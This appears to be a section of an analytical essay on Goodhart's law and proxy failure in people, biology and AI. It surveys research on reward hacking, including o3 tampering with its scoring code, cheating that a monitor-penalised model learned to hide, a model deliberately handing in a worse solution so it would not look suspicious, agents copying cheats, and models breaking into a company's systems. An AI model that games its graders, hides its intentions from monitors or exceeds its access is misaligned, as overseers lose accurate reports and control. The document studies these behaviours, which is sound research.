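In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) obtained a guarantee that requires neither independence nor light tails. It assumes that proxy and true reward have a correlation r under the starting policy, and measures departures from that policy by the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1, where P and Q are the new and old probabilities. The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours outputs that used to be very rare. If a policy raises the probability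 of some output from one in 10¹⁸ to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is about 0.03 and the chi-squared divergence is about 10¹².

The guarantee follows in a few steps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their starting averages. The proxy is then r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1. A change of policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ². Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward, so

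true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the probabilities of a chatbot's answers, but for a system that takes many actions in a row, they apply it to how often the system encounters each situation and takes each action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, each slightly smaller dose of insulin looked harmless, but together the doses led to very different blood sugar levels.

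They tested the penalty on five tasks. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The table shows the median true reward, and higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, chi-squared penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
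| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

All five proxies did serious harm when optimized without a penalty, but improved on the starting policy when a penalty was added. The penalised proxy achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. These results are hard to reconcile with the survey's claim that optimization "systematically forces" a model to exploit its proxy's blind spots.

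The results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who could not measure the true reward would have to guess that strength. With the usual KL penalty, the chatbot reached a true reward of 16.81, nearly as high as with the new penalty. This "true" reward again came from a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on directly because they had found that enough optimization could exploit it too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their framework.

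### A flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The ratings came from real people, so the problem was the gap between what people rate highly and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out this gap.

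OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent this problem. The new version did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, but this trial relied on much the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so it was likely to repeat the same error. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

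The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about overoptimization than the experiments are. OpenAI changed several things at once, including the mixture of rewards, and it has not shown that quality rose and then fell as training on a fixed proxy continued. It also described its explanation as an early assessment. If users gave more thumbs-ups to agreeable answers, training would have made such answers more common whether or not the model knew how they would be scored.

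## Do current language models game their measures as people do?

OpenAI's update could have made ChatGPT sycophantic without the model containing any information about how users would rate it. A teacher who drills her class on old exam papers, by contrast, knows how the class will be tested and acts on that knowledge. Language models can write out their reasoning and answer questions about what they have just done, so researchers can look for signs that the models also know how they will be judged and act on it.

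### Three tests

A model would be gaming its measure much as the teacher does if it met three conditions:

- It represents the measure. It contains information about how somebody will score its output, and it uses this information.
- It distinguishes a high score from what the people who set the task want.
- It changes its behaviour when the measure changes, even if what people want stays the same.

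The teacher meets all three conditions. She knows that test scores affect her pay, she knows that the authority really wants children who can read, and she would drill spelling if the authority switched to a spelling test.

Each condition rules out something that looks like gaming. In 2016, a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a race or of how anyone would score it. A more knowledgeable system might mistake the score for the whole task. Another might understand that the two differ but only repeat a trick that worked in training, in which case it would keep using the trick after it stopped raising the score.

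### Cheating that the model disowns

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports many examples from programming and AI research tasks, mostly by OpenAI's o3. Some models interfered with the code that scored them, and others found the answer the scorer was using.

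On one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, where o3 could read the entire scoring function. This suggests that access to the scoring function made cheating more likely, although METR notes that the second set was also harder.

After o3 proposed one plan to cheat, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently defended what it had done. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. Even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

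The ten answers show that o3 could tell the difference when asked, but not that it had drawn the distinction while planning. A model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, gives a closer view of its planning. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that models trained on programming tasks wrote in their chain of thought that they intended to cheat, and that a second model could catch them by reading it. When the researchers made the second model's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention.

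Training penalised cheating only when the model's reasoning revealed it, so it would have favoured concealed cheating whether or not the model planned to conceal it. The resulting behaviour looks like that of an official who learns to keep incriminating memos out of the files, but it need not have involved any such intent.

There is also evidence from inside the networks, collected in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was tracking its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is good evidence that the network used the information,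 because the researchers intervened on it directly.

A model can be wrong about the measure. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog explains that a model may correctly recognise that it is in a safety test, but conclude that the test rewards obedience when it should refuse dangerous instructions. METR also saw o3 try to read stored answers that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a behaviour o3 had learned by cheating in training. The model may have been mistaken about this particular task, or just acting out of habit.

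*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. Meinke's examples show that either can happen without the other.

| | Reasons about what will score well | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the designers intended | Leaves the tests alone because a grader would probably notice tampering | Simply solves the problem |
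| Does something else that scores well | Cheats because cheating would score higher | Steers the boat in circles |

Only the left-hand column resembles the teacher, and it includes a model that never cheats.

### Changing what the grader wants

If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, gave models false beliefs about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed to match.

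They first used harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook pages. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The second copy's documents had it the other way round. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the two copies mostly use single quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

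logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R))

A positive value means the model sides with the grader, and a negative value means it sides with the leadership. The measure uses log-odds so that it stays meaningful when a model already chooses one style almost all the time.

The method is elaborate for two reasons. A model told in its instructions what the grader prefers may suspect a trap and do the opposite. A model may also attribute one party's preference to another. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style and reasoned that the leadership must favour it too. Giving the two parties opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

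The researchers tested their method on three models, each deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, though the model trained to please users often appeared to prefer the grader.

They then applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their preferences among those other parties changed much less. The increase was smaller and not always clear on two of the four main task sets.

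Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it then needed to finish its task. In some documents the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and in others these preferences were reversed. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
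|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The supposed change in the grader's preference roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 for the late one. The late version also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so the main effect was that it became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership now supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

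This is the closest anyone has come to a direct test of the third condition, and the late version of o3 largely meets that condition. But the evidence for a trend comes from one training run, on mostly short tasks, and the versions of ChatGPT that people use have had safety training. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3 using the same method. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents did not work on it. Nobody yet knows which explanation applies to Olmo 3, so the o3 result may not be typical.

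Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning can make a system pursue a displayed payoff, such as a balance or a score. The system kept doing so in areas outside its training, at the expense of the real task. This shows that training can produce the behavior, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary training does.

### Cheating by example

In Khrushchev's meat campaign, officials in other regions copied the extravagant promises made in Riazan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether cheating also spreads by example among AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a file editor to work through a task. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

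Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and required the agent to report any problem it could not solve as specified. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which showed what each teammate had submitted in the last round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received this sentence, while agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 without it. The sentence gave information about the measure but did not change the rule against cheating, so this is also evidence for the third condition.

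Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid explains this with research on descriptive norms, the standards people infer from what others do. People are more likely to break a rule after seeing someone else break it with approval. In support of this, agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their reasoning, and adding a line saying an audit had reversed that decision cut copying from 96% to 68%.

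But 68% is still a lot of copying. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. An agent trying only to get its code accepted had little reason to copy code that the reviewer had just rejected, and a clerk who had seen a colleague get caught would presumably be more careful. The file also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, so some may have been copying the only method that seemed to work. Vaid accepts that the two explanations are compatible.

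Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with a single planted cheater, to see how far cheating would spread. Agents could see the work of six neighbours but not whether anyone had accepted it. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating reached 30% after three rounds where the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12% where they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

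In an institution, people remember what they got away with and pass it on to new colleagues. Vaid's agents did this much less reliably, and the effect of an earlier cheat depended mostly on the text in the agent's context. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had started with an empty file.

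The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to get false mathematical proofs past an automatic checker and saved the method for future runs. The platform added every accepted proof to a common library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

It is hard to tell from such incidents how much of the cheating happened because agents saw others cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes this point about a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem in most of the experiments by choosing which agents saw a cheat.

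### Large differences between models

Vaid also gave the faulty problems to other models. Most of them cheated far more often after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Anthropic's models are unlikely to be immune as a group. In a study Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

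OpenAI's models also differed from one another. When the shared file contained one accepted cheat, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time, gpt-4.1 86% and gpt-5.6-terra 58%. When it contained none, they cheated 44%, 9% and 17% of the time, respectively, so gpt-4.1 cheated less than gpt-5.6-terra without an example but more with one.

Developers train all such models on imperfect measures, yet the models' rates of cheating range from zero to 96% on the same kind of problem. Imperfect measures alone therefore do not determine how much a model cheats, and something in how developers choose tasks, rewards and safety training must matter a great deal. A low rate does not prove that a model is honest, because a test counts only the cheating it detects, and Baker and colleagues showed that training can make cheating harder to detect.

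### Does reward become the aim?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand reward. In reinforcement learning, it strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens computations about rubbish and bins, but the robot need not have a concept of reward, let alone want it. Turner expected that trained systems would not value reward primarily and for its own sake. If he is right, comparing reward to a wage is misleading, because a wage motivates only people who already want money.

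*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a paper from November 2026, supports this account of what reward does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows the changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, let z be 1 if an output has some trait and 0 if it does not, and suppose that a step of training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor w, which averages 1. The share of outputs with the trait then changes by

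E[wz] − E[z] = Cov(w, z)

For example, if 10% of outputs have the trait and training makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the share rises to 15%. The paper's first experiment used a small artificial system with a trait that did not affect the reward but was correlated with something that did. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

The same equation also shows where Turner's conclusion could fail. Reasoning about the grader is itself a trait, so it will become more common if the outputs it produces score better than average. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the general principle that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected. The paper treats a "motivation" only as a way to predict what a system will do, and doesn't claim that anything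 inside the system resembles a human desire.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread, so that researchers can test arguments about those pressures quantitatively. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward. In the model, enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts very rare.

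A small calculation shows why the variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose training lasts 12 rounds. A habit that suits one kind of task doubles in weight in each round spent on that task, while reasoning about the grader grows by only 50% in each round, whatever the task. With only one kind of task, the habit grows 4,096-fold and the reasoning about 130-fold. With four kinds of task and three rounds on each, every habit grows only eightfold, while the reasoning still grows about 130-fold.

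Turner was right that nothing in reinforcement learning makes reward a model's aim by definition, and Højmark and colleagues accept this. Their results are evidence against assuming that models will learn only task-specific habits. But the results cannot show whether o3 valued reward for its own sake, because a model that sought approval as a means to something else would score the same on their measure. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seeking also apply to several related aims.

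Meinke, who worked on both the o3 study and van der Weij's framework, thinks that current models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. He points to an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that act, so the models must have worked out that it would lead to a high score. That is plausible, but a general habit of getting past obstacles could also have led to the break-in, and the result on Olmo 3 is a reason to doubt that reward-seeking is universal.

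### What the models lack

METR paid its human testers for high scores, but it knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally sees. The models, including o3, received nothing for their scores, because METR's evaluations were not part of their training. Pay can explain why a teacher drills her class, but o3's cheating must come from what its training rewarded earlier.

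People with careers have reasons to look beyond the next score. Soviet factory directors held back output so that next year's plan would not be too hard. Højmark and colleagues cite a faintly similar case from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission and handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". However, it was avoiding detection on a single task. None of these experiments tested whether a model would accept a lower score now to get an easier target later.

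The Soviet frauds often needed several people to agree on a false story. Vaid's agents copied one another without any agreement, and when a cheater recommended its method in the team chat, the others cheated no more than before. An honest warning reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. An agent that copies code from a shared file has not colluded with anyone, though agents in a future system might collude to deceive whoever checks their work.

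People's private interests also tend to last. A teacher wanted her salary before the authority introduced the test and will still want it if the test is abolished. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may show on one kind of task and not another. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that such motives might also be unstable, and could give way to more ambitious ones while a model is in use. Hennessy and Goodhart's lender can correct for manipulation because applicants' costs and wishes stay roughly the same when the formula changes. By contrast, a developer who measured a model's motives would have to measure them again after further training, and perhaps when the model began a different kind of work.

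## Is there one mechanism behind the human, biological and machine cases?

A language model that cheats on a programming task and a Soviet factory director who games his quota may go wrong for the same underlying reason. Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza, who between them work in neuroscience, economics and biology, argue for a common mechanism in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They list two dozen cases of what they call proxy failure, including body counts in Vietnam, search-engine rankings and drug addiction. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2024 with commentaries by other researchers.

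### What counts as an agent

John and colleagues describe every case as a regulator pursuing a goal by giving agents feedback based on a proxy. The regulator can be a central bank, a market, or all the peahens in a population. An agent is anything the feedback acts on. It must have more than one way of producing the proxy, but it needs no aims or awareness.

Their theory consists of three propositions:

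- A system with a goal will usually pursue it through a proxy, because it cannot observe the goal directly, cannot foresee every consequence and has to rank its options on a single scale.
- Feedback based on the proxy creates a pressure that pushes proxy and goal apart.
- Proxy and goal do move apart unless something counterbalances this pressure.

The pressure arises if the feedback has consequences for the agents and they can raise the proxy in ways that don't serve the goal equally well. Good lessons improve both a child's reading and her test score, but drilling on old test papers may improve only her score. Rewarding the score encourages drilling, perhaps at the expense of reading for pleasure, which may improve her reading without raising her score. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to offer more ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal equally well, though they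 say nobody has rigorously tested this.

A peacock is an agent in their sense because peahens choose mates by their tails. Males with the largest tails leave the most offspring, so tails get larger over the generations even though no peacock is trying to grow a larger one. In another of their evolutionary cases, the agent is the inherited trait itself.

Early pregnancy in primates and horses is a more detailed example of selection without intent. A mother's body originally relied on luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved chorionic gonadotropin, a hormone that mimics it. An embryo that made more of this hormone was more likely to survive, whether or not it was healthy, so genes for higher production spread. As the hormone became a poorer guide to health, selection favoured mothers whose bodies required more of it, and then embryos that produced more still.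 Embryos now make what John and colleagues call "heroic" amounts, and mutations have made the hormone last longer in the blood.

They call this kind of escalation a proxy treadmill and compare it to grade inflation. Princeton University once tried to stop inflating its grades. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up.

An agent can also be smaller than an organism. In John and colleagues' account of addiction, the agents are neural representations of possible actions. The regulator is the brain circuitry that prioritises behaviours, and the proxy is a dopamine signal that normally tracks an action's value. A drug raises the dopamine signal directly, which strengthens the representation of taking the drug even though the drug does the person no good. John and colleagues note that a pattern of connections between neurons cannot plan to deceive anyone.

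They also write that research on AI has shown that "intentional gaming is not necessary for proxy failure to occur". In two of their four AI cases, the agents are the strategies or outcomes open to the AI system, and the regulator is the system's own architecture. In the other two, the agents are online content and websites, and the regulators are a social media company and a search engine provider. The AI system itself is not the agent in any of the four. They are right that intent is unnecessary. Best-of-n selection is probably clearer evidence for this than the mostly theoretical work they cite, because the scores have no effect on how the language model writes. But they go too far when they add that proxy failure is a consequence of optimization in itself. For example, harder selection kept raising average ability in the case of the job candidates with normally distributed test errors.

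### Whose failure is it?

A proxy fails only in relation to some goal, and in biology somebody has to decide what the goal is. The ecologist Peter Nonacs disputes two of the biological cases on these grounds. A huge tail that handicaps its owner is a bad proxy if a peahen's goal is healthy sons, but a good one if her goal is grandchildren, because other peahens will want to mate with her large-tailed sons.

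Nonacs also disputes an example about marsupials, whose newborns have to crawl to a teat to survive. In 1920 a researcher saw 18 newborn opossums reach a pouch and compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that this race has led newborns to develop exceptionally strong forearms at the expense of the rest of the body. Nonacs replies that a newborn that wins a teat but dies before breeding leaves no descendants, so selection should already have produced the balance between strong forearms and later survival that also suits the mother.

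Tuomas Pernu of the University of Eastern Finland concludes more generally that "one system's failure is another one's success." He finds the language of goals and agents misleading in a theory about something that isn't supposed to depend on intentions. John and colleagues defend it as convenient shorthand, since biologists often describe organisms as if they had goals without claiming that anything in the organism represents them. This is a fair defence of the wording, but it doesn't settle who decides what the goal is.

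Pernu proposes that the common structure is adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with controlling things whose behaviour is uncertain or changing. On his account, proxy failure occurs when one adaptive system tries to control another and the second adjusts in response. This describes mothers and embryos well, and also a lender and its applicants, but not best-of-n, where the gold score still falls even though the language model and the reward model both stay fixed. Pernu also concedes that "adaptive" means different things in engineering and biology. An engineer's controller changes its settings as conditions change, while a biological adaptation is a trait that has spread through a population.

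Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, attributes the problem to the goals. He argues that justice, safety and sanctity have no correct translation into a number, so it makes little sense to say that a proxy for them has succeeded or failed. In his view, a social system keeps going because people share the illusion that it is achieving its goals. For example, the Catholic Church has lasted for many centuries, even though people can sincerely observe its rites without becoming saints, as mafiosi do in films. He makes an exception for goals with a clear test, such as checkmate in chess.

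If he is right, then for a quality like helpfulness there may be no V for the formulas to describe. But a goal can be too vague to measure and still rule some outcomes out. Even without a definition of good health care, we can see that the hospital in Bristol failed the patients who lost their sight while they waited. Clear goals don't prevent cheating, either. Models cheat on programming tasks, even though whether a program works is much closer to checkmate than to sanctity in how clearly it can be defined.

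### Feedback, conflict and foresight

Some proxies are bad from the start, rather than corrupted by a feedback loop. Jakob Kapeller and colleagues give the example of scientific publishers, whose profit margins range from 20 to 40%. Profit is a poor measure of how well these firms serve science, because researchers write and review the articles without payment. Kapeller and colleagues conclude that many failing proxies fall outside the theory, much as regressional Goodhart falls outside the usual wording of Goodhart's law.

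The psychologist Bruce Burns points out that some proxies keep working under constant use. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and this shortcut does not seem to become less reliable with use. He suggests that it lasts because a person's memory has no aims that conflict with those of the rest of the mind. The way to prevent proxy failure may then be to align the agent's goals with the regulator's instead of looking for a better proxy.

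The shortcut may also last because nothing optimizes it. A memory does not grow stronger because it makes some event seem common. Best-of-n separates the two explanations because it applies strong optimization pressure without conflicting aims, and the proxy still fails. Aligning an agent's goals would therefore not be enough if the regulator kept selecting hard by a flawed measure.

Jonathan Bartlett objects that John and colleagues treat natural selection and the choice of an action as the same process. A person can take a step because of where it will lead, but natural selection cannot favour a trait for a benefit that has not yet arrived. A salesperson in Mihnea Moldoveanu's commentary illustrates the difference. Each quarter she earns 10% on her first million dollars of sales, 15% on the second and 20% on anything above that. Spreading $4 million of sales evenly over the year earns her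 $400,000, while closing every deal in the same quarter earns her $650,000. She can work this out before she has sold anything, whereas blind selection could favour the trick only after somebody had used it by chance.

In AI, best-of-n sampling and the algorithm that trains a network respond only to scores that answers have already received. A model that reasons about its grader, however, may find a method that has never been rewarded. John and colleagues' theory covers both cases, but it doesn't help a developer tell which one she is dealing with or whether small failures will appear before large ones.

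### Borrowing from machine learning

Researchers have also applied ideas about machines to people. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues cite a 2022 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, that begins with overfitting. A developer trains an image classifier on one set of labelled pictures but wants it to do well on new ones. At first the classifier improves on both. Later it starts to fit accidental features of the training pictures, and its performance on new ones stops improving and often gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein called this the strong version of Goodhart's law and applied it to schools, research funding and elections, describing this as an analogy.

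*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats overfitting as an instance of the law and extends its results to public policy and education. It models the proxy in each case as the goal plus an error, so its conclusions apply wherever the error behaves as the model assumes, whereas an analogy between the cases would provide no such test.

Sohl-Dickstein's remedies come from machine learning too. Developers prevent overfitting by stopping training early, penalising extreme settings and adding random noise. For society, he suggests suspending trading when markets become too volatile, charging a little for each email and holding school tests at unpredictable times.

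The teacher who divides ten hours between reasoning and drill shows when stopping early would work in a school. Suppose she starts with two hours of each, which gives learning of 2.83. As the bonus grows, she first fills her six spare hours with drill, and learning rises to 4.24. Then she begins to cut reasoning, and learning falls to 3.16. Learning rises and then falls, as in overfitting, and an authority that stopped raising the bonus in time would keep the gain. But if she already divided all ten hours evenly, learning would fall as soon as she moved any time to drill, so the authority would do best to offer no bonus.

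Another of Sohl-Dickstein's results depends on a curve's number of parameters (adjustable values), which has no obvious counterpart in a school system. When he fitted curves to ten data points, those with 4 or 10,000 parameters were smooth, but one with 10 passed through every point and swung wildly in between.

Researchers in several fields have proposed using more than one proxy. Heather Browning and Walter Veit recommend it for the study of animal welfare, which long relied on signs of stress such as hormone levels, and Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining proxies in AI. How well this works depends on the mechanism. If an employer averages four tests with independent errors, each with variance 1, the top scorer among 1,000 applicants has an expected ability of 2.90, compared with 2.29 for a single test. But an education authority that averages four tests of drill still has only a measure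 of drill.

### A common equation

Braganza had earlier proposed treating the proxy as the cultural counterpart of biological fitness. This suggests looking for a common core in the full version of the Price equation, whose simplest form described how training spreads a trait. Here w is again the factor by which selection multiplies each case, and ΔV is the change in the goal within that case. A case might be an embryo, a school or a possible answer. Then

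change in average V = Cov(w, V) + E[w · ΔV]

The first term is the effect of selecting among cases. Best-of-n has only this term, because it doesn't change any of the answers. If w increases linearly with the proxy, the term has the same sign as Cov(U, V), so selection helps the goal until proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the remaining cases. The second term is the effect of changes within cases. When a teacher moves from an even split to pure drill and nobody is hired or fired, this term accounts for the whole fall in learning from 4.47 to 3.16.

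The equation holds for people, embryos and language models only because it is an accounting identity, so it gives no reason to expect V to fall. Predicting a fall requires knowing how the relation between proxy and goal changes as selection proceeds, or how agents respond to the measure, and these differ from case to case.

Narrower results do carry over between fields. Keith Harris argues in his commentary that a costly biological signal can stay reliable if the cost of each extra unit is fixed, but tends to inflate if that cost can fall quickly. Hennessy and Goodhart similarly assume that their lender knows what manipulation costs the applicants.

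John and colleagues concede that existing formal models are specific to individual fields, and that it is unclear what a model of the unified mechanism would look like. Their third proposition also makes the theory hard to refute, because it attributes any divergence between proxy and goal to the pressure, and any lack of divergence to something restraining that pressure. Testing the theory would require measuring the restraint separately.

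They do make one prediction that researchers could test this way. Firms whose internal measures drift too far from profitability go bankrupt, so proxy failure should be worse where regulators face no such selection. Their example of an economy without this restraint is the Soviet factory that made one giant nail, a story they call apocryphal.

### Checking the cases one by one

In one biological case, many female birds and fish prefer redder males, perhaps because red pigments are hard to obtain or depend on good health. Some male fish make other pigments that may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look brighter.

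| Case | Mechanism in evidence | What researchers have checked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks (M3) | None of the four fits cleanly | Forecasts failed after a reform freed a spread that the old rules had fixed | How much the targets themselves contributed |
| Soviet quotas | Adversarial | Bonuses depended on the plan, and official files record fraud | How common undetected fraud was |
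| Sexual selection | Causal, or adversarial if genetic interests count as aims | Some males look redder without more of the usual pigment | Whether females have worse offspring as a result |
| Best-of-n | Regressional and probably extremal | The gold score falls although nothing adapts | How the errors depend on the goal, and how well the gold model matches people |
| Language-model agents | Adversarial in at least some models | A late version of o3 followed the grader's supposed preferences | How many models do so, and whether their aims last |

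The case that gave the law its name fits John and colleagues' theory worst. The pressure they describe requires feedback that rewards or selects agents according to the proxy, but company treasurers gained nothing from a higher M3. The corset did penalise banks for taking in extra deposits of a kind that counted towards M3, but the equation had already failed by then.

John and colleagues try to fit Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms into their scheme. They call causal and adversarial Goodhart functionally equivalent because the two differ only in how the proxy rises. But that difference matters when choosing a remedy. A doctor who knows that a patient's thermometer has been under the cold tap can take the temperature again, but a lender that corrects its formula has to expect applicants to adapt to the new one.

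They describe regressional Goodhart as a move into a region where the proxy becomes a worse approximation. But with normally distributed errors, the relationship between score and ability is the same at every score, so their second proposition holds here only in the weak sense that the gap between the two grows.

Majka and El-Mhamdi note that their theorems leave out malicious agents, and they call for studies of how heavy the tails of real proxies are. Such studies may be impossible for the most general AI systems. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can observe the tail of the error in a general-purpose system, because nobody can fully specify the goal. They conclude that harm from continued optimization is "a plausible default". Not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is heavy. Their better reason is that the proxy leaves many features of the goal unconstrained. This is closer to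 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted features than to the theorems about tails, and it depends on whether those features compete with the measured ones for limited resources.

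## Can the law support predictions of catastrophe from powerful AI?

Too much optimization has made chatbots give worse answers and caused traffic jams in simulations. Neither result is catastrophic, but people often cite Goodhart's law as a reason to expect catastrophe from more capable systems. They may be making any of four claims, and the stronger ones need extra premises.

### Four claims of rising strength

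| Claim | What it needs beyond the claim above it |
|---|---|
| The proxy overstates the goal | Only that somebody selects for a high value of a proxy that contains error |
| More pressure stops helping | For example, errors with a heavier tail than the goal |
| More pressure leaves things worse than no optimization | Errors that depend on the goal, for example because unmeasured features compete with measured ones for resources |
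| Enough pressure is catastrophic | Disastrous states that score highly, a system able to reach them, and nobody who stops it in time |

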